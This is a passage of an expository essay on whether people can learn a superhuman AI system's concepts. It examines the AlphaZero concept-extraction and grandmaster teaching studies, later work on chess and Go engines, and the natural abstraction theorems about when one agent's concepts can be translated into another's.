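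Students that trained on prototypes improved much more than students that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the remaining ones as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This is good evidence that the vectors picked out something that carries over to new positions. But these students also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so some of the benefit must have been general, perhaps because positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree are better training material than ordinary ones.

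This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. The article gives this figure together with the rule for choosing the student, so the removed vectors may include ones for ideas that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had, as well as ones that no student could learn. The figure therefore does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

### Filtering by novelty

A teachable concept may still be one that every grandmaster knows. To estimate whether it was new, the researchers asked whether they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games or from human games. They used a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the data each one accounts for. Call the directions from human games h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games a₁, a₂ and so on. The novelty score is

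```
novelty(v, k) =  min over β  ‖v − (β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … + βₖhₖ)‖
               − min over γ  ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + … + γₖaₖ)‖
```

The first line is the smallest possible error in rebuilding v from k human directions. The second is the smallest possible error with k of AlphaZero's directions. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Using the same k on both sides matters because AlphaZero's games have more directions in total, which would otherwise give them an advantage. The article takes these directions from the matrix usually called U. But with one row per position, only the columns of the matrix usually called V have an entry for each activation, so those columns fit the formula.

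Suppose the vector is (1, 2, 2), the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0), and AlphaZero's are (0, 0, 1) and then (0, 1, 0). With one direction each, the human error is √8 ≈ 2.83 and AlphaZero's is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the score is the difference, about 0.59. With two directions each, the errors are 2 and 1, so the score is 1. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's error was smaller for every number of directions they tried.

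The second filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. Four grandmasters later studied a small selection of them.

The score measures how well human games cover a concept, not whether people understand it. Players may know an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it, and positions from their games may involve ideas neither player noticed. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, because its vectors came from its own games. An activation that never varied in those games can't help separate a chosen line from a rejected one, so the optimisation would leave it out of the vector.

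Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to judge. Almost any complex chess concept is related to a familiar one, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, and any description in words will make it sound familiar. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. They also drew a graph of how strongly each surviving vector is connected to concepts with known labels. One was linked to Stockfish's measure of the space that White controls.

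### What the numbers support

The rank comparison is the main evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something missing from human play, but it is indirect because a direction is not a concept. One concept might use many directions, and many concepts might be different mixtures of a few. A higher rank also doesn't show that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones. At layer 19 the two ranks add up to 16,126, which is less than the layer's 16,384 activations, so the ranks alone don't rule out that the two sets have no direction in common, though that is very unlikely for games played under the same rules. Using more positions than there are activations prevents the sample size from limiting the rank, but it doesn't show that the rank has stopped rising, so a larger sample of human games might have narrowed the gap.

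The method could find only concepts that the network represents as a single direction in its activations. It would miss a concept that depends on two activations both being high, or on one being high only when another is low. It would also miss a concept spread thinly across thousands of activations, because the optimisation looks for vectors with few nonzero entries. Each optimisation looks for a single vector behind a plan, although Schut and colleagues accept that several concepts may motivate one plan. They acknowledge that they may overlook concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, but point out that linear methods have found a wide range of complex concepts in other networks. That is a good reason to start with linear methods, but it is little evidence that they can find the concepts that no method has found yet.

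Another difficulty is that AlphaZero may choose a line because of calculation rather than a concept. Schut and colleagues name computing power as one source of superhuman play but set it aside to concentrate on knowledge. The optimisation can't separate the two, since the search might choose a line only because it leads to a winning capture eight moves later. The teachability test partly deals with this. The student chooses its moves without search in positions it has not studied, so the result of one particular calculation would not help it.

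The same test keeps only concepts that can be taught by example, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught that way. That is the most important question for legibility. The student also has the same structure as its teacher and shares the early part of its training, so it might quickly learn a concept that would baffle a grandmaster. A grandmaster, on the other hand, can use words and analogies, and might learn a concept that the student failed to learn from examples.

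The approach would need changes for a successor to AlphaZero written as explicit code. A programmer could easily record the program's variables and the options it rejects as it runs. But an ordinary program does not learn from examples, so there would be no obvious student for the teachability test. Researchers might have to train a separate network as the student, or test every candidate concept on people.

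### Later work on game engines

Outsiders have had little chance to check the work on AlphaZero, as McGrath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sharing its code or weights was technically infeasible. Most later research has therefore used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a similar design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts behind a sequence of moves to Leela, considering both its network and its tree search. The researchers aimed to find new strategic concepts and sort them into a taxonomy, and they released their code.

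A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations in terms of a list of features:

x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + b

Here x is the vector of activations, each d is a fixed direction that stands for a feature, each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. Nearly all the f(x) are zero for any one input. Schut and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for each concept, whereas an autoencoder learns all its features at once. The autoencoder needs no labels, and it can help separate features that a network has packed into the same activations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives this separation as the reason for using the method. But each feature is still a direction, so the method is still restricted to linear concepts.

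*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained such autoencoders on activations from after the sixth layer of networks that play chess and Othello. The chess autoencoders recovered facts about the board, such as where the pieces stand. This is a useful test of the method because researchers can check these features against the board, but they can't do the same for a feature that represents an idea nobody has had.

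Other researchers have studied what Leela's network uses to choose a move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that processes the board as 64 separate squares. Such studies use activation patching, in which researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered one, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the chosen move changes. This can show that an activation affects the move, which a probe can't. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues used the technique to show that Leela's network represents good future moves internally. They also trained a probe that found the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time in positions where Leela's analysis gave a single best line. So the network, which people had thought of as the engine's intuition,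 does some looking ahead, and a vector taken from it may combine a concept with a short calculation.

Less work has been done on other games. At about the time of McGrath and colleagues' study, researchers searched for known concepts in programs that play Hex and Go, and the Go study took its concepts from written commentary on games. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used language models to explain why one move is better than another, rather than examining the engine's internals. It scored each explanation by how well the motif it described carried over to new positions. When asked directly for an explanation, the models did badly and often described surface features of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, has them look for properties that appear after one move but not after the other. One example compares Viswanathan Anand's pawn push to d4, in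 a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, with c4, which Stockfish rated higher. BinProp nearly tripled the average score, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

BinProp compares two continuations, much like the comparison of chosen and rejected lines in AlphaZero's search. Because it works from moves, people could use it on an engine whose weights they can't see. It also states concepts in words rather than as vectors. But a language model has to be able to put each concept into words, so BinProp seems more likely to find familiar ideas in unexpected places than ideas for which chess has no vocabulary.

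## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The students in the teachability test were earlier versions of AlphaZero, so their success is weak evidence that people could learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues took 13 of the concepts that had passed both filters to four grandmasters, all in the top 0.004% of the world's ranked players. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four were Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Kramnik. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play for the earlier work on its familiar concepts.

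### Three phases

The study resembled chess training, in which a coach sets several puzzles on one theme. Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept, and its solution was the move AlphaZero chose. In the first phase, each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts and summarised their thinking in their own words. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried four new puzzles on each concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random to avoid making either set systematically harder.

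Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues allotted two hours to the first phase, one to the second, in which players studied the solutions, and two to the third. A player with three concepts could spend about twenty minutes on the solutions for each. They also counted a correct move as wrong if the player had chosen it for the wrong reason. This rule is sensible because a lucky guess wouldn't carry over to the next position.

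All four players did better after studying the solutions:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These counts come from the journal version. The preprint gives only percentages, and the fourth player's final score of 44% corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal's table lists a gain of six points for that player, which fits 16 puzzles better than 15. One puzzle may have been dropped, or the journal's 15 may be a misprint, but the total barely changes.

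Each player had a different set of concepts, because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible and didn't know beforehand which ones people could learn. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### One concept that a player learned and one that a player did not

One concept involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In the first example, White has to find a square for a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural choice that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

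Black's h-pawn will help shelter the king. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, Black attacks White's queen a few moves later, and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, this leaves White better because Black's king is vulnerable, even though players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop together at six. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

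The second example of this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, five moves later, offers the pawn directly in front of its king to gain space and open up the board. The grandmaster missed this idea too and called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles share or why AlphaZero would group them under one concept. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third. The improvement is promising, but it is a difference of only two puzzles.

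The preprint also describes a concept its player did not learn, that of putting space ahead of material. Material is the total value of a player's pieces. Space is, roughly, the part of the board that a player's pawns have claimed and the opponent's pieces can't safely enter. A player who gives up a pawn for space is certain to lose a point of material. In return, the opponent's cramped pieces get in one another's way, but this may not matter for many moves.

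Every grandmaster knows that space can be worth a pawn, so the player can't have failed because the idea was new. AlphaZero is better at judging when the space is worth the pawn, and four examples may be too few to teach that judgment. The pawn weakness may also be easier to learn because a player can check it. The sacrifice works with the pawn on one square and fails with it on the next, and a grandmaster can play through both lines to see why. A space advantage has no single moment when its benefit becomes visible. The labels don't explain the difference between the two results, since the researchers had also linked the concept about weaknesses to Stockfish's measure of space.

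### Familiar ideas in unexpected places

Schut and colleagues think that grandmasters and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they consider relevant to a position. Players learn early that certain kinds of position call for certain plans, and tend not to consider others. AlphaZero never learned those habits. It gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The journal version adds that AlphaZero was trained to find the best move, whereas a person may choose a slightly worse one that will trouble a particular opponent who is tired or short of time.

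The players' comments fit this account. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but once they had seen the solutions, they could also describe them in ordinary chess terms. If the researchers are right, the unfamiliar part of AlphaZero's knowledge is when to apply familiar ideas. Similarly, a programmer who finds a standard routine in an unexpected part of a program might read it easily but struggle to see why it is called there.

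*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a simpler explanation, that the grandmasters may have known the concepts but calculated less well than the engine. Its author thinks that people often spot the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later, and that comparing ideas is harder than finding them. In the bishop example, a player may well have considered provoking the pawn but not seen that the queen sacrifice would work.

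Calculation errors probably explain some of the first-phase failures. They don't explain the improvement so easily, because nobody's calculating ability rises much in an afternoon. But learning a concept can change which lines players calculate. For example, someone who has just seen a queen sacrifice succeed is more likely to follow such a line to the end instead of dismissing it at the first step. Researchers could separate the effects of concepts and calculation by letting players choose which lines to check with an engine. Players who lacked only calculation would then solve most of the puzzles without any teaching.

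### How much the scores show

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. A standard error estimates how much an average varies by chance, and 0.12 looks too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, whatever the size of each change. The researchers may have used another method, but the result is less certain than they report. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

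Pooling the puzzles gives somewhat stronger evidence that the players improved. If they had not, a gap at least as wide as the one between 13 of 52 and 24 of 51 would arise by chance only 2 or 3% of the time. But this calculation treats the puzzles as independent, which is doubtful when several of them share a player and a concept. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

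The study had no control group, so even if the gain is real, something other than the concepts may have caused it. By the third phase, the players had seen a dozen or more solutions that went against normal practice, and they may simply have learned to distrust the natural move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They guarded against the same problem with the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who study surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts and then take the same final test. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so other researchers could run that experiment with other strong players, though they would not have the original players' individual answers.

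The study counted a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a weakness from a chess coach's point of view, since another move might be just as good and matching AlphaZero on a few puzzles doesn't show that anyone will win more games. But it is close to the right measure of legibility, which depends on predicting new cases. The grandmasters went from predicting AlphaZero's choice a quarter of the time to nearly half, on positions selected because the choice was hard to see.

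The grandmasters were also about as well prepared as anyone could be. The researchers chose them because they expected only experts at the frontier of chess knowledge to grasp ideas beyond it, and they thought other groups might need a different teaching method. The study therefore provides little evidence about ordinary club players. The closest parallel in software would be a few of the world's best engineers studying a stronger system's code.

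### The exact form taught nobody

Each concept had an exact written form, its concept vector, before the teaching began. The researchers used the vector to select puzzles, and the grandmasters learned from the puzzles without ever working with the vector. The researchers had no description of the concept in words to give them.

This matters for explicit code because it shows that having a concept in precise form is different from understanding it. A stronger system might write a program that defines each concept just as exactly, in lines a reader could execute by hand, and the reader might still need worked examples to see what the concept is for. The cosine program raised the same difficulty on a tiny scale.

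The parallel between a concept vector and code is limited, because the numbers in the vector refer to activations that have no names, whereas a line of code may refer to variables and helpers that the reader has already learned. People in Muggleton and colleagues' experiments could apply a short written rule whose terms they knew. A program built on many layers of invented helpers would be harder to understand than that rule but easier than the vector. The study doesn't compare the two teaching methods, since no one tried to teach a grandmaster from the vector.

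Explicit code might make good examples easier to produce. A programmer could run the program on thousands of inputs, with and without one helper function, and collect the cases where its decision changes. Those cases would serve as the puzzles, and the decisions made with the helper would be the solutions. Showing the reader that those decisions are good may be harder. A grandmaster can play through AlphaZero's line and see White end up with the better position. An engineer who studies a strange choice in the design of an AI system may have nothing comparable to look at until somebody has built the system and run it for some time.

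### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go players have had programs stronger than themselves for about ten years, whereas the grandmasters spent only an afternoon with AlphaZero's concepts. The turning point was move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players traditionally build on the third and fourth. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a stronger version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as concluding that "humans are completely wrong" about the game after thousands of years of improving their tactics.

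Go programs that could play at this level became freely available in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of professional play using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the strong program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's preferred one. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

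Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. The researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before, and subtracted its number from 60, the last move they examined. A game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. This score should fall over time, because each game adds to the known sequences, but it jumped after the new programs arrived. These first new moves also got better. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, they rated 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality before the programs arrived, and only 0.09 lower afterwards.

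Players could have achieved much of this improvement by memorising the machine's moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. They found a similar improvement after excluding the moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40% of the professionals' moves. Quality also improved for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had become unique by move 21. It improved, too, in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

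These tests make pure memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against partial memorisation. Go players learn standard corner sequences, and a player can reuse one in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. The measure of quality also comes from a program, so it partly reflects how far professionals have adopted the machine's way of judging positions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as such a program, and suggests that players copy its solutions and pass them on. A move copied from a machine can still be novel, because it is new to the human record.

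A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how professionals trained. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a separate study, by Shin and colleagues, that comes closest to having a control group. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is better evidence of cause than the chess study, but it concerns access to a program and not the teaching of any particular concept.

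Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined nearly 750,000 moves by Go professionals and found that decisions improved when players drew on an AI program's suggestions, according to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of individual moves was stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones, perhaps because they had fewer habits to unlearn.

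Two points per move can add up over a game, but people remain far weaker than the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and that of AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, at 5,185. Taken literally, a gap of nearly 1,300 points means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The ratings are only roughly comparable, because a program that strong can be rated only by playing other programs.

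Go players improved without anyone extracting concepts for them. The programs showed them strong moves, estimates of who was winning and likely continuations, and the players drew their own lessons. Their gains may have levelled off because they had absorbed most of what can be learned this way, or because the rest depends on calculation that no person can match. The Go studies aren't enough to decide between these explanations, and nobody in them tried grouping the examples by the concept behind them, as was done with the four grandmasters.

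## The natural abstraction hypothesis and when concepts can be translated

Grandmasters and Go players improved by studying machines' choices, but nothing guaranteed that they could learn the machines' concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some reason for optimism. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain summaries, so very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If so, a stronger system's code should rest largely on ideas that people already have or can recognise. Supporters have also proved theorems about when one agent's concepts can be expressed in terms of another's, and the theorems' conditions help show where the hypothesis might fail.

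### The hypothesis and where it comes from

The main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis is John Wentworth, who devised the pavement model with the missing labels. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that many kinds of agents selected by evolution or training to do well in our world will converge on similar abstractions. The second is that people mostly use these same abstractions. The third is that the abstractions mostly consist of information that still matters far from its source.

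The last claim rests on how quickly most details stop mattering. Wentworth's example is a set of billiard balls that bounce around a table without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles an observer's uncertainty about a ball's direction. If an error of one nanometre doubled in the same way, it would reach about 7 centimetres after 26 collisions, more than the width of a ball. The total energy stays the same, so someone who looks at the table much later can still learn how much energy the balls started with, but almost nothing about where they were.

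Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, information stays relevant over an unlimited distance only if it passes almost perfectly from each neighbourhood to the next. Noise wipes out the rest. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't specify how far away an observer has to be before the details disappear. In his talk slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that the surviving summaries are usually small compared with the world they describe, and that science could not work as it does unless this were often true.

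The other main argument comes from language. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for which of them show an apple. Learning an arbitrary rule from examples would require a label for every possible image. Children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they heard the word, by noticing things in the world that a word might refer to. People must also notice the same things as each other, or they would not understand one another.

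This agreement is strong evidence that people converge on shared concepts. It is weaker evidence about machines, because children have similar brains and senses, so some of the agreement may come from those rather than from the world.

In the interview, the host objected that people sometimes change their concepts, as when they stopped calling whales fish. Wentworth replied that categories are clusters of similar things with blurred edges, and that a whale lies near the edge of two clusters. Someone interested in the shape of its body would do better to think of it as a fish. Biologists group it with mammals because they can now read genes and mostly want to know about metabolism and descent. The reply is reasonable, but it makes convergence depend on what an agent can observe and wants to know. A system with better instruments than ours and different purposes might draw different boundaries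 for the same reason biologists did.

Wentworth also said that his framework can't yet handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, although he considers them clearly natural. This gap matters for reading code because invariants and rotation, the ideas that explained the sorting routine and the cosine program, are mathematical. So are many of the ideas a machine would need to design a learning algorithm.

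*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of technical AI safety research, estimates that the theory has between one and ten full-time researchers. Besides Wentworth, it names David Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which internal parts avoid this problem. They call the internal parts latent variables, meaning quantities an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

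The standard example is a gas in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. X₁ lists the position and velocity of every molecule in one small region of the gas, and X₂ does the same for another small region far from the first. While the temperature is unknown, the two lists carry information about each other, because fast molecules in one region make fast molecules in the other more likely.

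A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have to do with one another. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help it to predict X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature does this for the gas. Collisions have scrambled everything else that the two regions might have had in common.

A latent variable is redundant if either part is enough to work it out:

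Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature also passes this test, at least approximately. A cubic millimetre of air holds about 3 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy determines the temperature to within about one part in 200 million.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Many variables meet only one. The complete list X₁ mediates between the two regions, because an agent that knows it has nothing left to learn about X₁ from X₂. But it isn't redundant, because X₂ doesn't reveal it. "Whether the gas is above 20 degrees" is redundant, except in the rare cases when the temperature is very close to 20, because a sample from either region gives the answer. But it doesn't mediate, because an agent that knows only this can still learn from one region how hot the other is.

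### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. In the gas example, the temperature determines whether the gas is above 20 degrees.

To prove the exact version, suppose the value of Λ is fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′. Let q be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both have this value is q², because they are independent, and also q, because they are always equal. So q = q², which means q is 0 or 1. Every possible value of Λ′ is therefore either certain or impossible, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

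A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable. If two agents each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit.

Real cases are only approximate, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a flip whose result is already known has none. For two parts, the bound is

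uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share after Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one part.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each batch, which is the side that came up more often. Flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates between the two batches with zero error.

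The median is almost redundant, because two batches rarely have different majorities. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time and leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty. An exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, well within the bound.

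The median isn't a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the median accounts for less than one of them, so it falls well short of mediating. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between the two halves of a long run of rolls. But the approximation is rough, because a batch of 1,000 flips doesn't reveal a coin's exact bias, so the bias has to be rounded to satisfy redundancy. Recording only its first decimal digit gives a redundancy error of about 0.3 bits and a mediation error of about 1 bit. Recording more digits reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error.

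### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose two agents, A and B, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that A can be sure B could work out A's latent variable from B's own, whatever B's is, if and only if A's latent variable is natural.

One half of the proof follows from the earlier theorem. A natural latent is redundant, and B's latent variable mediates, so B's determines A's.

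The other half follows from two poor models that B might have. B could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, which is a poor explanation but meets the mediation condition. The guarantee then holds only if A's latent variable is a function of X₁. B could equally have used X₂, so A's latent variable must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements define redundancy.

A variable that isn't natural may still translate. The theorem shows only that translation isn't guaranteed for every model B could have, and real people don't use the strangest ones. The theorem also doesn't establish that either agent will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they often will, though they offer an intuition for this rather than a proof. An agent that has to predict one thing from another with limited memory has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, and an agent that can't rely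 on any single input has a reason to track what is redundant.

### Which agent has to meet which condition

For a person to read an AI system's concept, the AI system has to be agent A and the person agent B. The AI system's variable must be natural over two sets of observations, the person and the AI system must make the same predictions about those observations, and the person's model must explain every connection between the two sets. The person's model then already contains the information that the concept summarises, perhaps scattered or under other names.

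This makes the theorem less reassuring about unfamiliar concepts, because a system that predicts better than people doesn't share their predictions, and its new concepts are likely to matter most where the predictions differ. Suppose two lamps in different buildings are always both on or both off, each half of the time. A person who has only ever looked at one lamp at a time treats them as unrelated, so their model meets the mediation condition without any latent variable. The AI system has noticed the pattern, and its latent variable is the lamps' shared state. That variable is perfectly natural, because either lamp reveals it and it accounts for everything the lamps share. Yet nothing in the person's model can be used to compute it.

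Small disagreements weaken the theorem's guarantee only slightly. A rule that Wentworth and Lorell prove in an appendix implies that if the person needs d more bits than the AI system, on average, to record what happens, the bound on the translation error grows by at most d. The person who thinks the lamps are unrelated needs two bits to record their states, and the AI system needs one, so the concept that the person lacks accounts for exactly one bit. The theorem therefore gives a firm guarantee for subjects that people and machines predict about equally well, which probably include most everyday objects, and a progressively weaker one as the machine's predictions become better than people's.

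In the opposite direction, a person may look for a human concept inside an AI system. The person is then agent A, and the human concept has to be natural. The AI system only needs to agree about the relevant observations and explain the links between them, which a strong system is likely to do wherever human predictions are already good. The guarantee is therefore easier to obtain when people look for their own concepts in the system than when they try to understand the system's concepts. For example, someone reading a successor's code might find a variable equivalent to temperature but still not know what the variables around it are for.

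Wentworth and Lorell's application to science works the same way. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, the old theory's natural latents must be expressible in terms of the new one. An engineer in 1850 could therefore have expected temperature to survive any later revolution in physics, but this guarantee would not have helped the engineer read a paper on quantum mechanics.

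### When only the whole carries the information

Some sets of observations have no natural latent. One example is two fair coin flips, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, together with their sum modulo 2. The only possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely.

A natural latent over these three bits would have to be readable from the first bit alone and also from the second bit alone. But those two bits are independent, and by the same q = q² argument, two independent quantities that always agree must be constant. A constant can't account for the dependence among the three bits, any two of which determine the third, so they have no natural latent.

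Allowing approximation doesn't solve the problem in this example. By the theorem above, if the redundancy error is ε bits for each of the three, the latent variable has at most 2ε bits of entropy. It therefore explains so little that the mediation error is at least 1 − 6ε bits, which means at least one of the two errors is 1/7 of a bit or more.

Grouping the bits differently can produce a natural latent. If the first bit is one part and the other two together are the second, the first bit qualifies, because the other two also reveal it. But an agent that set apart the second or third bit instead would find a different latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide up their observations, and in this example that agreement determines which concept they find.

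Critics of the theory object that many useful concepts resemble the three bits more than they resemble temperature. The state of a single atom is equally consistent with a dog, a cat and an elephant, because what makes something a dog is how its parts are arranged. A large enough piece of a dog, or a fragment of its DNA, would reveal the species, but a precisely built machine may have no piece that reveals the whole in this way. For example, one arm could be in the same position whether the machine is digging or travelling.

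The objection applies at least as well to programs, since no single line of the cosine program reveals the idea of rotation. Few programs are so easy to read that each part reveals the idea behind the whole.

Proponents accept that full redundancy is too strong a requirement for most everyday abstraction and have tried several replacements. One weaker condition requires only that an agent can recover the latent variable after losing any one part. The complete state of the three bits meets this condition, since any two bits determine the third. But that latent variable is just the original data, and an abstraction is supposed to leave something out.

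Another proposal is that a concept should be recognisable from most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts. Some codes defeat the simplest version of this rule, because any 2% of the parts reveals a message while a single part reveals nothing. Each part of such a code has to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the parts might repair the rule, but nobody has proved this yet.

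It may also help to observe the parts over time. A dog stays a dog from one second to the next, so every frame of a video contains the information that it is a dog. The critic who raised the dog example found this unambitious, because many abstractions seem to be about information that parts carry only jointly. Another suggestion is to build concepts in levels, with molecules defined over atoms, cells over molecules and animals over cells. This seems the most promising for code, since programmers already build helpers out of simpler helpers, but it has not been worked out in detail.

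### "Is a function of" does not mean "easy to compute"

All these theorems are about information and don't account for the work needed to extract it. If one agent's latent variable determines another's, some function maps the first to the second, but that function may be impractical to compute or very hard to find.

For example, the number 15,347 is the product of two primes and completely determines them, though most people would need a while to find 103 and 149. When the primes are several hundred digits long, the product still determines them, so translating from the product to its factors involves no error by the definition used in the theorems. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find those factors in a reasonable time.

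Explicit code is the extreme case, because the full text of a program determines every output, the number of steps it will take and whether any of its parts are unnecessary. In information-theoretic terms, a reader who has the text has no uncertainty left. Yet most of the difficulty described so far, from Shell's gap sequence to Lion's three lines, concerns readers who have the full code. The theorems can show that a concept is in principle available to people, but legibility depends on how much effort they need to understand it.

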